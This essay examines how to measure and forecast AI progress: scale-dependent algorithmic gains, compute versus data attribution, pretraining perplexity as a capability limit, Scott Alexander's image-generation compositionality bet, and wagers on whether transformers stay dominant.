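The gain from an algorithm can depend on how much compute is used, which complicates the meaning of "pure scaling". Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. At that year's compute levels it was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM, and at 2023 levels it was 352 times as efficient, with no new technique added in between. A plot of efficiency against time would show steady algorithmic progress over those six years, although the increase came from greater compute. Chinchilla's rule is also hard to classify. Most people would call it an algorithmic improvement, but it only changes how much a developer increases parameters and data, and the pure-scaling reading of Harth's prediction already allows developers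 to increase both.

### Choosing the starting point

If gains depend on scale, the same models can have different, equally correct rates of progress depending on which older method they are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose training compute grows at the historical rate of 4.1 times a year. The models' efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but their gain over an ordinary transformer is always twofold, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

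The choice of reference matters a lot when judging what "2020 methods" could do with more compute. GPT-3, from 2020, was already a transformer, so the 352-fold advantage over LSTMs doesn't apply to it. Dividing the headline 3,360-fold improvement by that factor leaves only about a tenfold improvement over a Kaplan-style transformer by 2023, excluding better data and everything done after pretraining. A forecaster who discounts a later model for "algorithmic progress since 2020" therefore has to specify which 2020 recipe is the reference.

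The exact numbers are unreliable because Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves across almost five orders of magnitude of compute, which greatly magnifies small errors in slope. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Ho, discussing an earlier version in which the total exceeded 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP, called the extrapolation heroic. LSTMs might also scale better than these experiments suggest, because researchers have spent years learning to tune large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs. Still, the two scale-dependent changes remained the largest part of the total in all the sensitivity tests, so the general conclusion is much more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

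### Compute at the frontier

Statistical studies of released models avoid the problem of tiny experiments, though they have to work with whatever companies disclose. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They asked how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, came from compute. Their regression is

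log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, after a correction for guessing. The period effect represents methods that the whole field shares, and the developer effect represents methods specific to one company. The remainder includes anything specific to one model.

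Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to compute. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, which scored 30.2%, with GPT-4.5, the best of the last, which scored 84.6%. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, or 3.7 tenfold increases. Each tenfold increase adds 0.79 log-odds, so compute contributes 2.9. They estimate that shared progress had the same effect as 7.5 times the compute, which is 0.88 of a tenfold increase and contributes about 0.7 log-odds. The last column of the table shows Llama 2's score after each change is applied separately.

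| Source of the change | Log-odds | Llama 2's score with this change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | 89% |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | 47% |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | 37% |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 11% |
| Total | +2.5 | 84% |

One row is negative because GPT-4.5 did much worse than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its size. Compute therefore accounts for more than 100% of the net improvement, which subtracts this shortfall, but only about three-quarters of the positive contributions, which exclude it.

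One possible explanation is that GPT-4.5 used less training compute than estimated. OpenAI did not publish the figure, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is four times the estimate given earlier for the largest models of 2026, although GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025. If the true figure was ten times lower, compute contributed 2.1 log-odds instead of 2.9, and most of the shortfall disappears. When the researchers repeated their analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from this source, compute was still the main driver of frontier performance.

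Another explanation is that extra compute helps less at the top of the range. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.47 log-odds instead of 0.79. At that slope, a 5,000-fold increase adds about 1.7 log-odds. The period effect in the same group was 0.80, which converts to a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(0.80/0.47), or about 50, compared with 7.5 for the full sample. The group has only 61 models, so the figure of 50 is very rough. But these are the models that matter for predictions about AGI, and for them compute seems to account for a smaller share of progress than in the headline result.

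For smaller models, technique clearly mattered more. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell about 50-fold over the period. Within the same company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A judge estimating what "GPT-4's recipe" would achieve with more compute would therefore face a wide range of answers even within one company.

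### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

MMLU-Pro can't measure progress for much longer, since a model that scores 85% has little room to improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues addressed this problem by combining many benchmarks. Their approach became the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the index uses item response theory, which also helps examiners compare students who took different exams. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark by finding the values that best explain all the scores. A model tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one makes it possible to compare models tested only on the easy one with models tested only on the hard one.

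Epoch AI uses this method to estimate that the best models improve by about 0.6 units a year on average, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It then combines this trend with figures on training compute to work out how much of the improvement came from software, meaning better algorithms and data.

That last step depends heavily on how much ability each order of magnitude of compute is assumed to add. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. If each order of magnitude adds 0.6 units of ability, compute supplies 0.36 of the annual 0.6 units and software supplies the other 0.24. That software progress is equivalent to 0.4 orders of magnitude of compute, or a 2.5-fold gain each year. If each order of magnitude adds only 0.3 units, software supplies 0.42 units, which is equivalent to 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a 25-fold gain each year. Halving this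 uncertain assumption therefore makes the estimated annual gain from software ten times as large, even though the models improve at the same rate. Stitching benchmarks together gives a better measure of ability, but it doesn't remove this difficulty.

A forecaster who uses such an index also has to specify whose version they will use. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

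### What six operations per parameter leave out

Mertens and colleagues calculated compute with the usual rule of thumb of 6N operations per word of training text for a model with N parameters. This is a good approximation for pretraining, but it omits any computing done outside pretraining.

The formula undercounts the compute used in reinforcement learning, because the model has to write the answers it learns from, which takes about 2N operations per word. If a model writes ten words for every word it learns from, writing takes 20N operations and learning takes 6N, so the formula counts less than a quarter of the total. It also omits the compute used to answer users' questions. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models for this reason. When they put them back, frontier progress looked less dependent on scale, although compute was still the largest factor.

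Outsiders cannot easily correct for this. Ho notes in Epoch AI's overview that too little public data exists on compute used after pretraining to work out a reliable trend.

The formula also leaves out the compute used to make training data. In the comparison behind the 50-fold fall in compute, the most efficient model is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at about 10²¹·⁴ FLOP. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training what was left to imitate the original. The FLOP figure does not include training the larger model, so part of the apparent saving is compute that Nvidia had already used.

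### How much came from data

Researchers usually call any progress that compute does not explain "algorithmic progress". Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that this is misleading, because most of that progress comes from better data. Developers used to train on raw web pages but now use heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do. Ho finds the argument persuasive. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. Progress of tenfold a year would make the later model about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are not very different.

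Patel and Han (2026) report the most direct test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public collection of training text, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They could not compare losses fairly because the models had learned from different text, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while moving from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

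Patel and Han consider gains from data and from recipes mostly independent. In a grid of all 49 combinations, the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. (The 88% in the work by Gundlach and colleagues is unrelated.) If the savings in compute were independent, the best data and the best recipe together would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. But Patel and Han's joint estimate of 1.57 times a year gives a factor of only about 15 over six years.

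How much credit data gets therefore depends on whether the data or the recipe changes first. If both single figures are measured from the 2019 starting point, changing the data first saves 12-fold and the new recipe then adds a factor of only about 1.25, so data gets 92% of the logarithmic gain. Changing the recipe first saves 3.7-fold and the data then adds a factor of about 4, so data gets 52%. Data gets the larger share either way, but "mostly data" could mean anything from just over half of the progress to nearly all of it.

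The choice of test also has a large effect. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than an older collection of ordinary web pages. Patel and Han think this is because their benchmarks consist mostly of questions about ordinary English prose. A programming test might well have reversed the order. They also did only one training run for each combination in the grid, and they expect the true uncertainty about recipes to be larger than their error bars because they could tune only a few settings.

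Other estimates of the gain from data are lower. One team claimed a tenfold saving for its new dataset, but most older web datasets in its comparison were within a factor of three of each other. Gundlach and colleagues took three as an upper limit for data, judged even that highly uncertain, and left it out of their main total.

None of these estimates comes from a model of frontier size, and there are reasons to expect different results at that scale. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully selected data. A large model can learn from almost any useful data, and strict filtering would leave it too little to train on. Recipes may matter more at large scale than the experiment could show. Patel and Han argue that many design changes contributed mainly by making huge training runs possible, because they kept the runs stable or within memory limits. Such a change might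 save no compute in a small experiment, yet without it the extra compute in a large run would be useless. If they are right, adding compute to an old recipe could fail for reasons that compute-equivalent gain does not measure.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", makes the boundary between data and compute even less clear. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute. Including the teacher's compute brings the total to 103% of the original, so distillation saves no compute, at least until the teacher has trained several students. Synthetic data raises the same question, since a company can use compute to generate text with one model and then count that text as better data for the next. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, although they say the leading labs obviously use it widely.

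This accounting is decisive for the pure-scaling reading of Harth's prediction, but makes no difference to the second reading, which also allows better algorithms and data. If "more data" includes text written by a stronger model, a developer could add new abilities to an old recipe by changing only the training data. A judge would need a rule about where the data may come from, as well as how much may be used.

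Ho's best guess from all the evidence is that software progress, including progress after pretraining, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. Published estimates run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. If the rate stayed constant for five years, the total gain would be 32 times at the low end of Ho's range and about 300 million times at the high end. These estimates are too uncertain to settle a bet on how much compute an older method would have needed.

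### From effective compute to perplexity

Despite these problems, at least one company wrote effective compute into its safety rules. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, required it to test models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. The rule no longer applies, but it shows how the choice of reference method can change a policy as well as a forecast. For the imagined series of mixture-of-experts models, effective compute grows 4.1-fold a year when measured against an ordinary transformer, and 4.1 × 1.63, or 6.7-fold, when measured against an LSTM. Under that rule, Anthropic would have to test the models about every twelve months with the transformer as the reference, and about every nine with the LSTM.

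In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies compare models by their perplexity after pretraining, a measure that needs no reference method. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower is better, and because the published figures are logarithms of perplexity, a perfect predictor would score zero. Pachocki gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

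The proposal was part of a plan for slowing down. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then publicly called for such limits (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Perplexity measures the combined result of compute, algorithms and data, so a company cannot get around a limit by relabelling an improvement. For the same reason, perplexity alone cannot be used to work out how much each contributed. This difficulty arose almost immediately with OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plotted 13 OpenAI models and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year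 afterwards, about seven times as fast.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user explained the sudden drop without assuming that AI had begun to speed up AI research. In this user's view, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once and use computing power that had gone unused. On this account, scale and technique both contributed to the drop, and the curve would look the same whatever the proportions. To separate them, outsiders would need to know at least how much compute each of the 13 models used.

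Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan saw several drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, and the main one for questions about scaling is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, and they could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

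Pretraining loss reflects the combined effects of size, data and design, which makes it useful for scoring predictions. If two models have the same pretraining loss and one is much more capable, better pretraining probably does not explain the difference. The comparison works best within one company, because perplexity depends on the text used for the test. OpenAI's test text comes from its own private code, so competitors cannot calculate a comparable figure.

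In his post, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, that would take around five or six months at the rate seen since February 2026, or roughly three years at the earlier rate. Because the forecast is tied to log-perplexity instead of a date, its timing depends on the pace of pretraining, and a slowdown in compute would not count against it. But only OpenAI can tell when a model has reached the threshold, and "transformative" still needs a definition.

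## The image-generation bet: a test that measured ability but not its cause

Studies of effective compute look back at models that companies have already built, whereas a bettor has to say in advance what would count as success. One small bet about scaling is now over. It began in June 2022, when Scott Alexander, who later reviewed the record of Cotra's forecast, was trying to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator. DALL-E 2 drew attractive pictures but often mixed up the parts of a request. When Alexander asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, one result was half human and half raven. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality, which means combining parts as a description specifies.

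Alexander guessed that "a slightly better language model" would solve most of these problems, probably within months. Vitor, a reader of his blog, thought this was naive. He believed that DALL-E 2 had no internal model of the world and that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI. Vitor offered to bet, and Alexander accepted.

Alexander gave his reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published questions that GPT-2 got wrong and had concluded that it was time to invest in different approaches. Alexander put nine of them to a later version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He expected the same to happen with images, and wrote that in a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically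 no different" and could solve all of these problems. He also granted that Marcus might still be right about some deeper missing ability, since a developer can fix every example on a list without supplying that ability.

### The terms

The two men agreed to test the best image generator available on 1 June 2025, with Alexander choosing which one that was. It would get five prompts:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
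2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
3. Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, on at least three prompts, at least one image showed the scene "correct in every particular". The loser would pay $100, and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement. Robots could replace people in the scenes because some generators refused to draw people.

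This bet had a deadline, a threshold and a judge, all of which Harth's prediction lacked. But its terms didn't limit how developers could improve the model. If the model met the threshold, Alexander would win whether they had changed its design, its data or its size.

Allowing ten attempts also made the threshold lower than it looks. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a hit rate of 6%, or three images out of fifty, could be enough. If each image independently had a 10% chance of being right, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and the model would pass three or more prompts about 77% of the time. Vitor soon decided that counting only the best image was too generous to Alexander, but he did not try to back out of the bet.

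### Five rounds of grading

Alexander graded several models himself. Surge AI, a company whose workers evaluate AI output, gave a second opinion in 2022. Its head later reported Surge's grades for two newer models in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024).

| Date | Model | Grader | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0/5 |
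| September 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Alexander | 0/5 |
| September 2022 | Google's Parti | Alexander | 2/5 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | Alexander | 3/5 |
| Soon afterwards | The same Imagen pictures | Surge AI | 1/5 |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | Chen | 0/5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen | 2/5 |
| Late 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3/5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern | 5/5 |

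In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory based on Imagen's pictures of a cat, a llama and a basketball. Readers protested, and Surge AI asked ten of its workers to judge the pictures. The workers clearly accepted only the cat. They split five to five on the best llama because some saw a globe on its rump instead of a bell on its tail. The basketball looked more orange than red, and nobody recognised a farmer or a cathedral.

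Alexander had passed the robot farmer because it wore a little hat. He thought it unfair to penalise Imagen for a robot that didn't look much like a farmer, since it was there only to get round Google's ban on drawing people. So a rule the bettors had added for convenience made one prompt harder to grade. The cat prompt had a different problem, because its wording doesn't make clear whether the cat or the man wears the hat.

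Surge AI also showed the pictures to people who had not seen the prompts and asked them to guess what the prompts were. None of them mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail. This is a useful check on graders who see what they expect to see. It is also stricter than the bet, because people leave out details when they describe a picture.

DALL-E 3 produced 11 correct images out of 50: nine of its ten cats and two of its ten farmers. It still failed, although three correct images would have been enough if each had been for a different prompt. Of the prompts it failed, it came closest on the fox. In one picture the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut, and in another the astronaut held the fox but the "lipstick" looked like a tongue or a cherry.

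Forecasters had expected a win. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, prediction-market users had put 62% on Chen granting one for 2023, and some of them reacted to his verdict with abuse. On Metaculus, the combined forecast of 85 people for *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) was 90%, but the question resolved "no". It would have resolved "yes" if Chen's graders had accepted either fox. The forecasters were predicting Chen's strictness as well as the models' ability, so their mistake is weak evidence that AI progress was slower than they thought.

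In late 2024 someone ran the prompts through Imagen 3 and judged that it got four right and missed only the raven. Alexander counted three, because he saw no lipstick on the fox. Both counts meet the threshold, but Alexander couldn't reach Chen to confirm a win and decided to wait for the deadline.

GPT-4o then passed all five prompts with its first image for each. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Other commenters objected that the ball was orange, the factory could have been a boiler room, the fox lacked a proper snout, and the lead lines in the stained glass did not join up. A judge would have had to uphold at least three of these complaints to reverse the result. Even then, Alexander could have asked for nine more images per prompt, so the win is solid as a finding about those five prompts.

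### Five prompts or a general ability

Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but disputed Alexander's description of it as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus argued that success on a few prompts does not show mastery. Within minutes he had found requests that GPT-4o failed. One was for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o got it wrong four times in a row. In the first attempt, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

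He also worried about contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data. The five prompts had been public for three years, and a developer could have had contractors make training examples for those scenes.

Alexander answered this in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. He had checked that the models did about as well on other prompts of the same difficulty. He also thought there was little material that could contaminate the test, since only AIs had made pictures for the prompts and written discussion shouldn't help an image generator. This second argument is weaker, because Surge AI had asked its workers to draw a robot farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball and published several of their drawings in 2022. GPT-4o also learned from text and images together, so it might have picked up something from three years of written discussion of the prompts, such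 as the explanation that the fox is the one wearing lipstick.

His check on other prompts is much better evidence, but he did not publish it as a graded test. Some readers ran their own tests. One asked ChatGPT for altered versions of scenes that Marcus had complained about in 2022, and got a correct stack of coloured blocks and a good picture of a horse riding a cowboy, but could not get a correct picture of a woman writing left-handed while her watch showed 3:20. Others found that clocks almost always showed ten past ten, however they phrased the request for a different time.

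As a remedy, a commenter suggested having Gwern write some prompts of similar difficulty and requiring the model to do reasonably well on those too. If Gwern had kept them secret until 1 June 2025, a large gap between the old prompts and the new ones would have revealed contamination. Researchers take similar precautions. *UniEvo-VL* (2026), for example, describes training on 50,000 prompts and reserving a benchmark's 800 official prompts for evaluation.

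Marcus's counterexamples have the opposite weakness. He looked for failures and stopped when he had enough, so his examples prove that GPT-4o's ability has gaps but are little evidence of how common those gaps are. Alexander also published an example of GPT-4o failing. He asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key, and GPT-4o did not get it quite right. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, though he admitted he couldn't prove it.

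His more general reply to Marcus is that pattern-matching and understanding differ only in degree. Models match increasingly deep patterns, and people call it understanding once the patterns are as deep as those humans can match. On this view, a model that fails on a harder prompt can't yet match deep enough patterns, but it isn't missing a separate ability. But nearly any record of successes and failures fits this account, and most such records also fit Marcus's.

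### Image models in 2026

Image models have since reached the limits of the older tests. GenEval, which dates from 2023, tests whether a model can draw a few objects with given colours, numbers and positions. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that the best score was 0.61 when GenEval came out and is now about 0.90. Some of the remaining failures are doubtful, because GenEval's automatic grader became less accurate as the pictures improved. *EPIC* (2026) describes a check in which GPT-5.5 judged some of the pictures that the grader had failed to be correct.

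Hu and colleagues then collected 801 prompts that are hard for the best models, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. The best image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, satisfied every requirement on 23.9% of the scored tasks. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 did so on 14.9%, and GPT-Image-1, the developer version of the GPT-4o generator that won the bet, did so on 5.2%. These results show that a model can pass all five of Alexander's prompts and still fail many others. They don't measure performance on ordinary requests, because Hu and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty.

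Marcus had offered Alexander a new bet. He predicted that failures of this kind would still be easy to find in late 2027 because of the inherent limits of LLMs. The prediction about failures is holding up so far, but testing it would require a definition of "easy", such as how many minutes a tester may spend and how many attempts the model gets. His explanation has the same defect as the title of Alexander's post. Failures in 2027 could result from an inherent limit or from a problem that developers fix in 2028.

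### Whether size solved the flubs

DALL-E 2 was trained on roughly 650 million captioned images, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026). *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) explains that the system made a picture in two steps. It relied on CLIP, a network that represents pictures and captions as lists of numbers, so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. First, a component called the prior turned the user's caption into the list that a matching picture might have. Then a diffusion model, the decoder, turned that list into a picture. Such a list can easily record that a scene contains an astronaut, a fox and lipstick without recording who is wearing the lipstick, which probably explains many of the errors.

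OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generator as an autoregressive model embedded within ChatGPT, and calls this a "fundamental difference" from DALL-E. An autoregressive model produces an image piece by piece, basing each new piece on the request and the pieces before it, much as a language model writes text. Outsiders don't know the details, but according to Interconnects, the best guesses are that GPT-4o makes a rough image this way and then passes it to a diffusion model to finish.

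The training changed too. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) credits joint training on online images and text, combined with "aggressive post-training". It says GPT-4o can handle 10 to 20 objects in a picture, while other systems struggle with five to eight. OpenAI gave no parameter count or training compute in either document. GPT-4o's generator may well be much larger than DALL-E 2, but the design, data and later training also changed, so nobody can tell from the bet how much size contributed.

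Alexander's most specific forecast, about DALL-E 3, did badly. The model arrived on time, but it passed two prompts instead of five, and it was more than a bigger DALL-E 2. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues attributed earlier models' failures to noisy and inaccurate captions in the training data. They trained a separate model to write detailed captions and found that image models trained on those captions followed prompts substantially better. They tested the effect of the training data by comparing three experimental models, which The Decoder reports were trained on human captions, short synthetic captions and detailed synthetic captions.

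The solution was not necessarily a breakthrough. Heise likens GPT-4o's generator to Parti, an autoregressive model that Google announced in June 2022, the same month as the bet. OpenAI had tried an autoregressive prior for DALL-E 2 but preferred diffusion, which did better with less training compute. Under the "known techniques" reading of Harth's prediction, with the cutoff moved to June 2022, GPT-4o would probably count as a success for those techniques. Some of Alexander's commenters had expected the problem to require a new paradigm beyond language models. OpenAI instead built image generation into a language model, so Alexander's first, offhand guess about a better language model looks more accurate than the title of his post.

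When Alexander claimed victory in 2022, he credited "simple scaling and normal progress". "Normal progress" covers almost any improvement short of a revolution, and the bet does support a claim that broad. But it is only weak evidence that size alone was enough. Suppose someone starts out equally confident in three hypotheses: bigger versions of DALL-E 2 would be enough, a new but achievable design is necessary, or the problem needs human-level AI. If these give Alexander a 90%, 70% and 5% chance of winning, his win changes their probabilities to about 55%, 42% and 3%. It nearly rules out the third hypothesis, which is Vitor's position, but barely favors the first over the second.

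Later results also show large gains without a larger image model. When Hu and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite each prompt for GPT-Image-2.5, the score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. On tasks that require working something out first, such as the dice, it rose from 6.5% to 55.8%, but on spatial tasks it fell from 18.4% to 12.5%.

### A bet that would have tested size

To test the title claim, someone would have to train the same design at several sizes, using the same kind of captions and the same later training, and test every version on the same unpublished prompts. Graders should not know which version produced each image. They should also report the share of correct images for each prompt, because counting a prompt as passed if the best of ten images is correct hides most of the improvement. Training a second design with the same compute would show whether a change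 of method could achieve the same results with less compute.

Google had already done part of this. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) reports consistent improvements in how well Parti's images matched the text as the model grew to 20 billion parameters. If Google had also run Alexander's prompts through the smaller versions, the results would have been better evidence of the effect of size than GPT-4o's perfect score is.

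The prompts would need to be moderately difficult. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, three versions of an open model called Sana, with 0.6, 1.6 and 4.8 billion parameters, scored 1.2%, 1.4% and 1.0%. These scores are not strong evidence that size doesn't help, because the prompts in those tests are so hard for small models that a real improvement might not show up.

Two people with $100 at stake can't pay for such an experiment, but they could have added a second question about the design of the first model to pass, such as whether it would still be a diffusion model guided by CLIP. OpenAI's description of GPT-4o would probably have been enough for Gwern to answer "no", even though the company never said how big the model was.

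## Wagers on whether the best models will still be transformers

Some people have made bets that depend only on a model's architecture. Architecture is the most concrete criterion for what counts as a current method, because an engineer can list a network's layers and describe what each one does, but nobody can tell from inspecting the network how much of its ability came from size.

Two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, made a bet in 2022 that falls due on 1 January 2027. The proposition, as reproduced in Manifold's play-money prediction market *Is attention all you need?*, is that on that day a "Transformer-like model" will still have the best results on most language tasks that have benchmarks. Frankle, then at the model-training company MosaicML, bet that this will be true, and Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, bet that it won't. Neither Manifold's page nor Rush's account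 of the bet gives the stakes. Rush later called the bet an "off-hand wager" in the abstract of an MLSys talk, *Do we need Attention?*, and a trader on Manifold complained that the bettors' own page contained no details.

Frankle explained his side in Weights & Biases' *Jonathan Frankle Neural Network Pruning and Training*. His customers still used convolutional networks, an older design for images, years after researchers had offered alternatives. He attributed this to good basic designs being hard to find, and he expected transformers to last for the same reason.

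Rush took the other side because he was interested in S4, an early state-space model, and wanted to believe that a small lab could still come up with something radically new. But by October 2022 he already thought he would lose, as he said in the CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode* (2022). Companies plan very large training runs years ahead, so he expected them to avoid risky changes even if a better architecture existed. In Redpoint's *Chief AI Scientist of Databricks Jonathan Frankle*, an interview from late 2024, Frankle was still arguing that new architectures were unlikely. In November 2026, Metaculus put the chance that transformers would lead on the day the bet falls due at 98%.

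### Attention, recurrence and the overlap between them

Arguments about what counts as a transformer are mostly about how a network passes information between tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Engineers call this mixing. A self-attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To process "it" in "Mary found the letter and posted it", the layer compares the query for "it" with the key of every token so far. If the key for "letter" matches best, most of the layer's output for "it" comes from the value for "letter". For token t, the output is a weighted sum over all tokens i up to t:

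output_t = Σ w(t, i) × v_i, with w(t, i) proportional to exp(q_t · k_i)

A transformer's attention layer has to keep a key and a value for every earlier token, and doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. *The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a significant bottleneck for long texts.

A recurrent layer instead keeps a state, a block of numbers whose size never changes. It updates the state after each token and computes its output from the state:

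S_t = a × S_(t−1) + new information from token t

State-space layers such as S4 and Mamba are recurrent layers whose updates are simple enough to train quickly on modern chips. Mamba also uses the current token to compute how much of its old state to keep, so it can learn when to retain information and when to let it fade. The computation per token stays the same however long the text is, but the layer cannot look up a detail that has dropped out of its state.

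Linear attention falls between the two. If the exponential in the attention formula is removed, the sum can be rearranged so that the layer no longer needs the separate keys and values:

output_t = Σ (q_t · k_i) × v_i = S_t q_t, where S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

This is the recurrent update with a = 1. Some state-space layers, including those in Mamba-2, use almost the same formula but let a change from token to token, so some researchers regard them as a form of linear attention. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* notes that linear attention and earlier state-space models had similar equations, and that Mamba's way of selecting information is closely related to the gates in an LSTM. So one can trace Mamba back to either attention or recurrence.

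Many developers now build hybrids, which combine both kinds of layer. Bae, Acun and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, describe hybrids as balancing quality and efficiency well, especially on long texts. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, write that hybrids can outperform pure transformers on both loss and later tests. A hybrid could therefore plausibly be the best model when a bet falls due.

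### Two hybrids under four rules

Under the rules of Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a model is a transformer if attention does more than half of the mixing between tokens, measured by the number of parameters in the relevant layers. Linear attention counts as attention, while Mamba, S4 and a recurrent design called RWKV do not.

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, listed permitted changes instead. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* depends on whichever model he considers most capable. The model must have self-attention, feed-forward networks (which process each token separately) and positional encoding (which marks the order of the tokens). Its developers may approximate attention in various ways and add state or recurrent layers "in combination with self-attention mechanisms", and he set no minimum share for attention.

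Jamba, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next are useful test cases. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* names both as hybrids in production. Jamba has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Qwen3-Next has one ordinary attention layer for every three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a kind of linear attention that can also correct what it has stored.

In a network of width d, a standard attention layer has about 4d² parameters and a standard Mamba layer about 6d². Attention's share of Jamba's mixing parameters is therefore roughly

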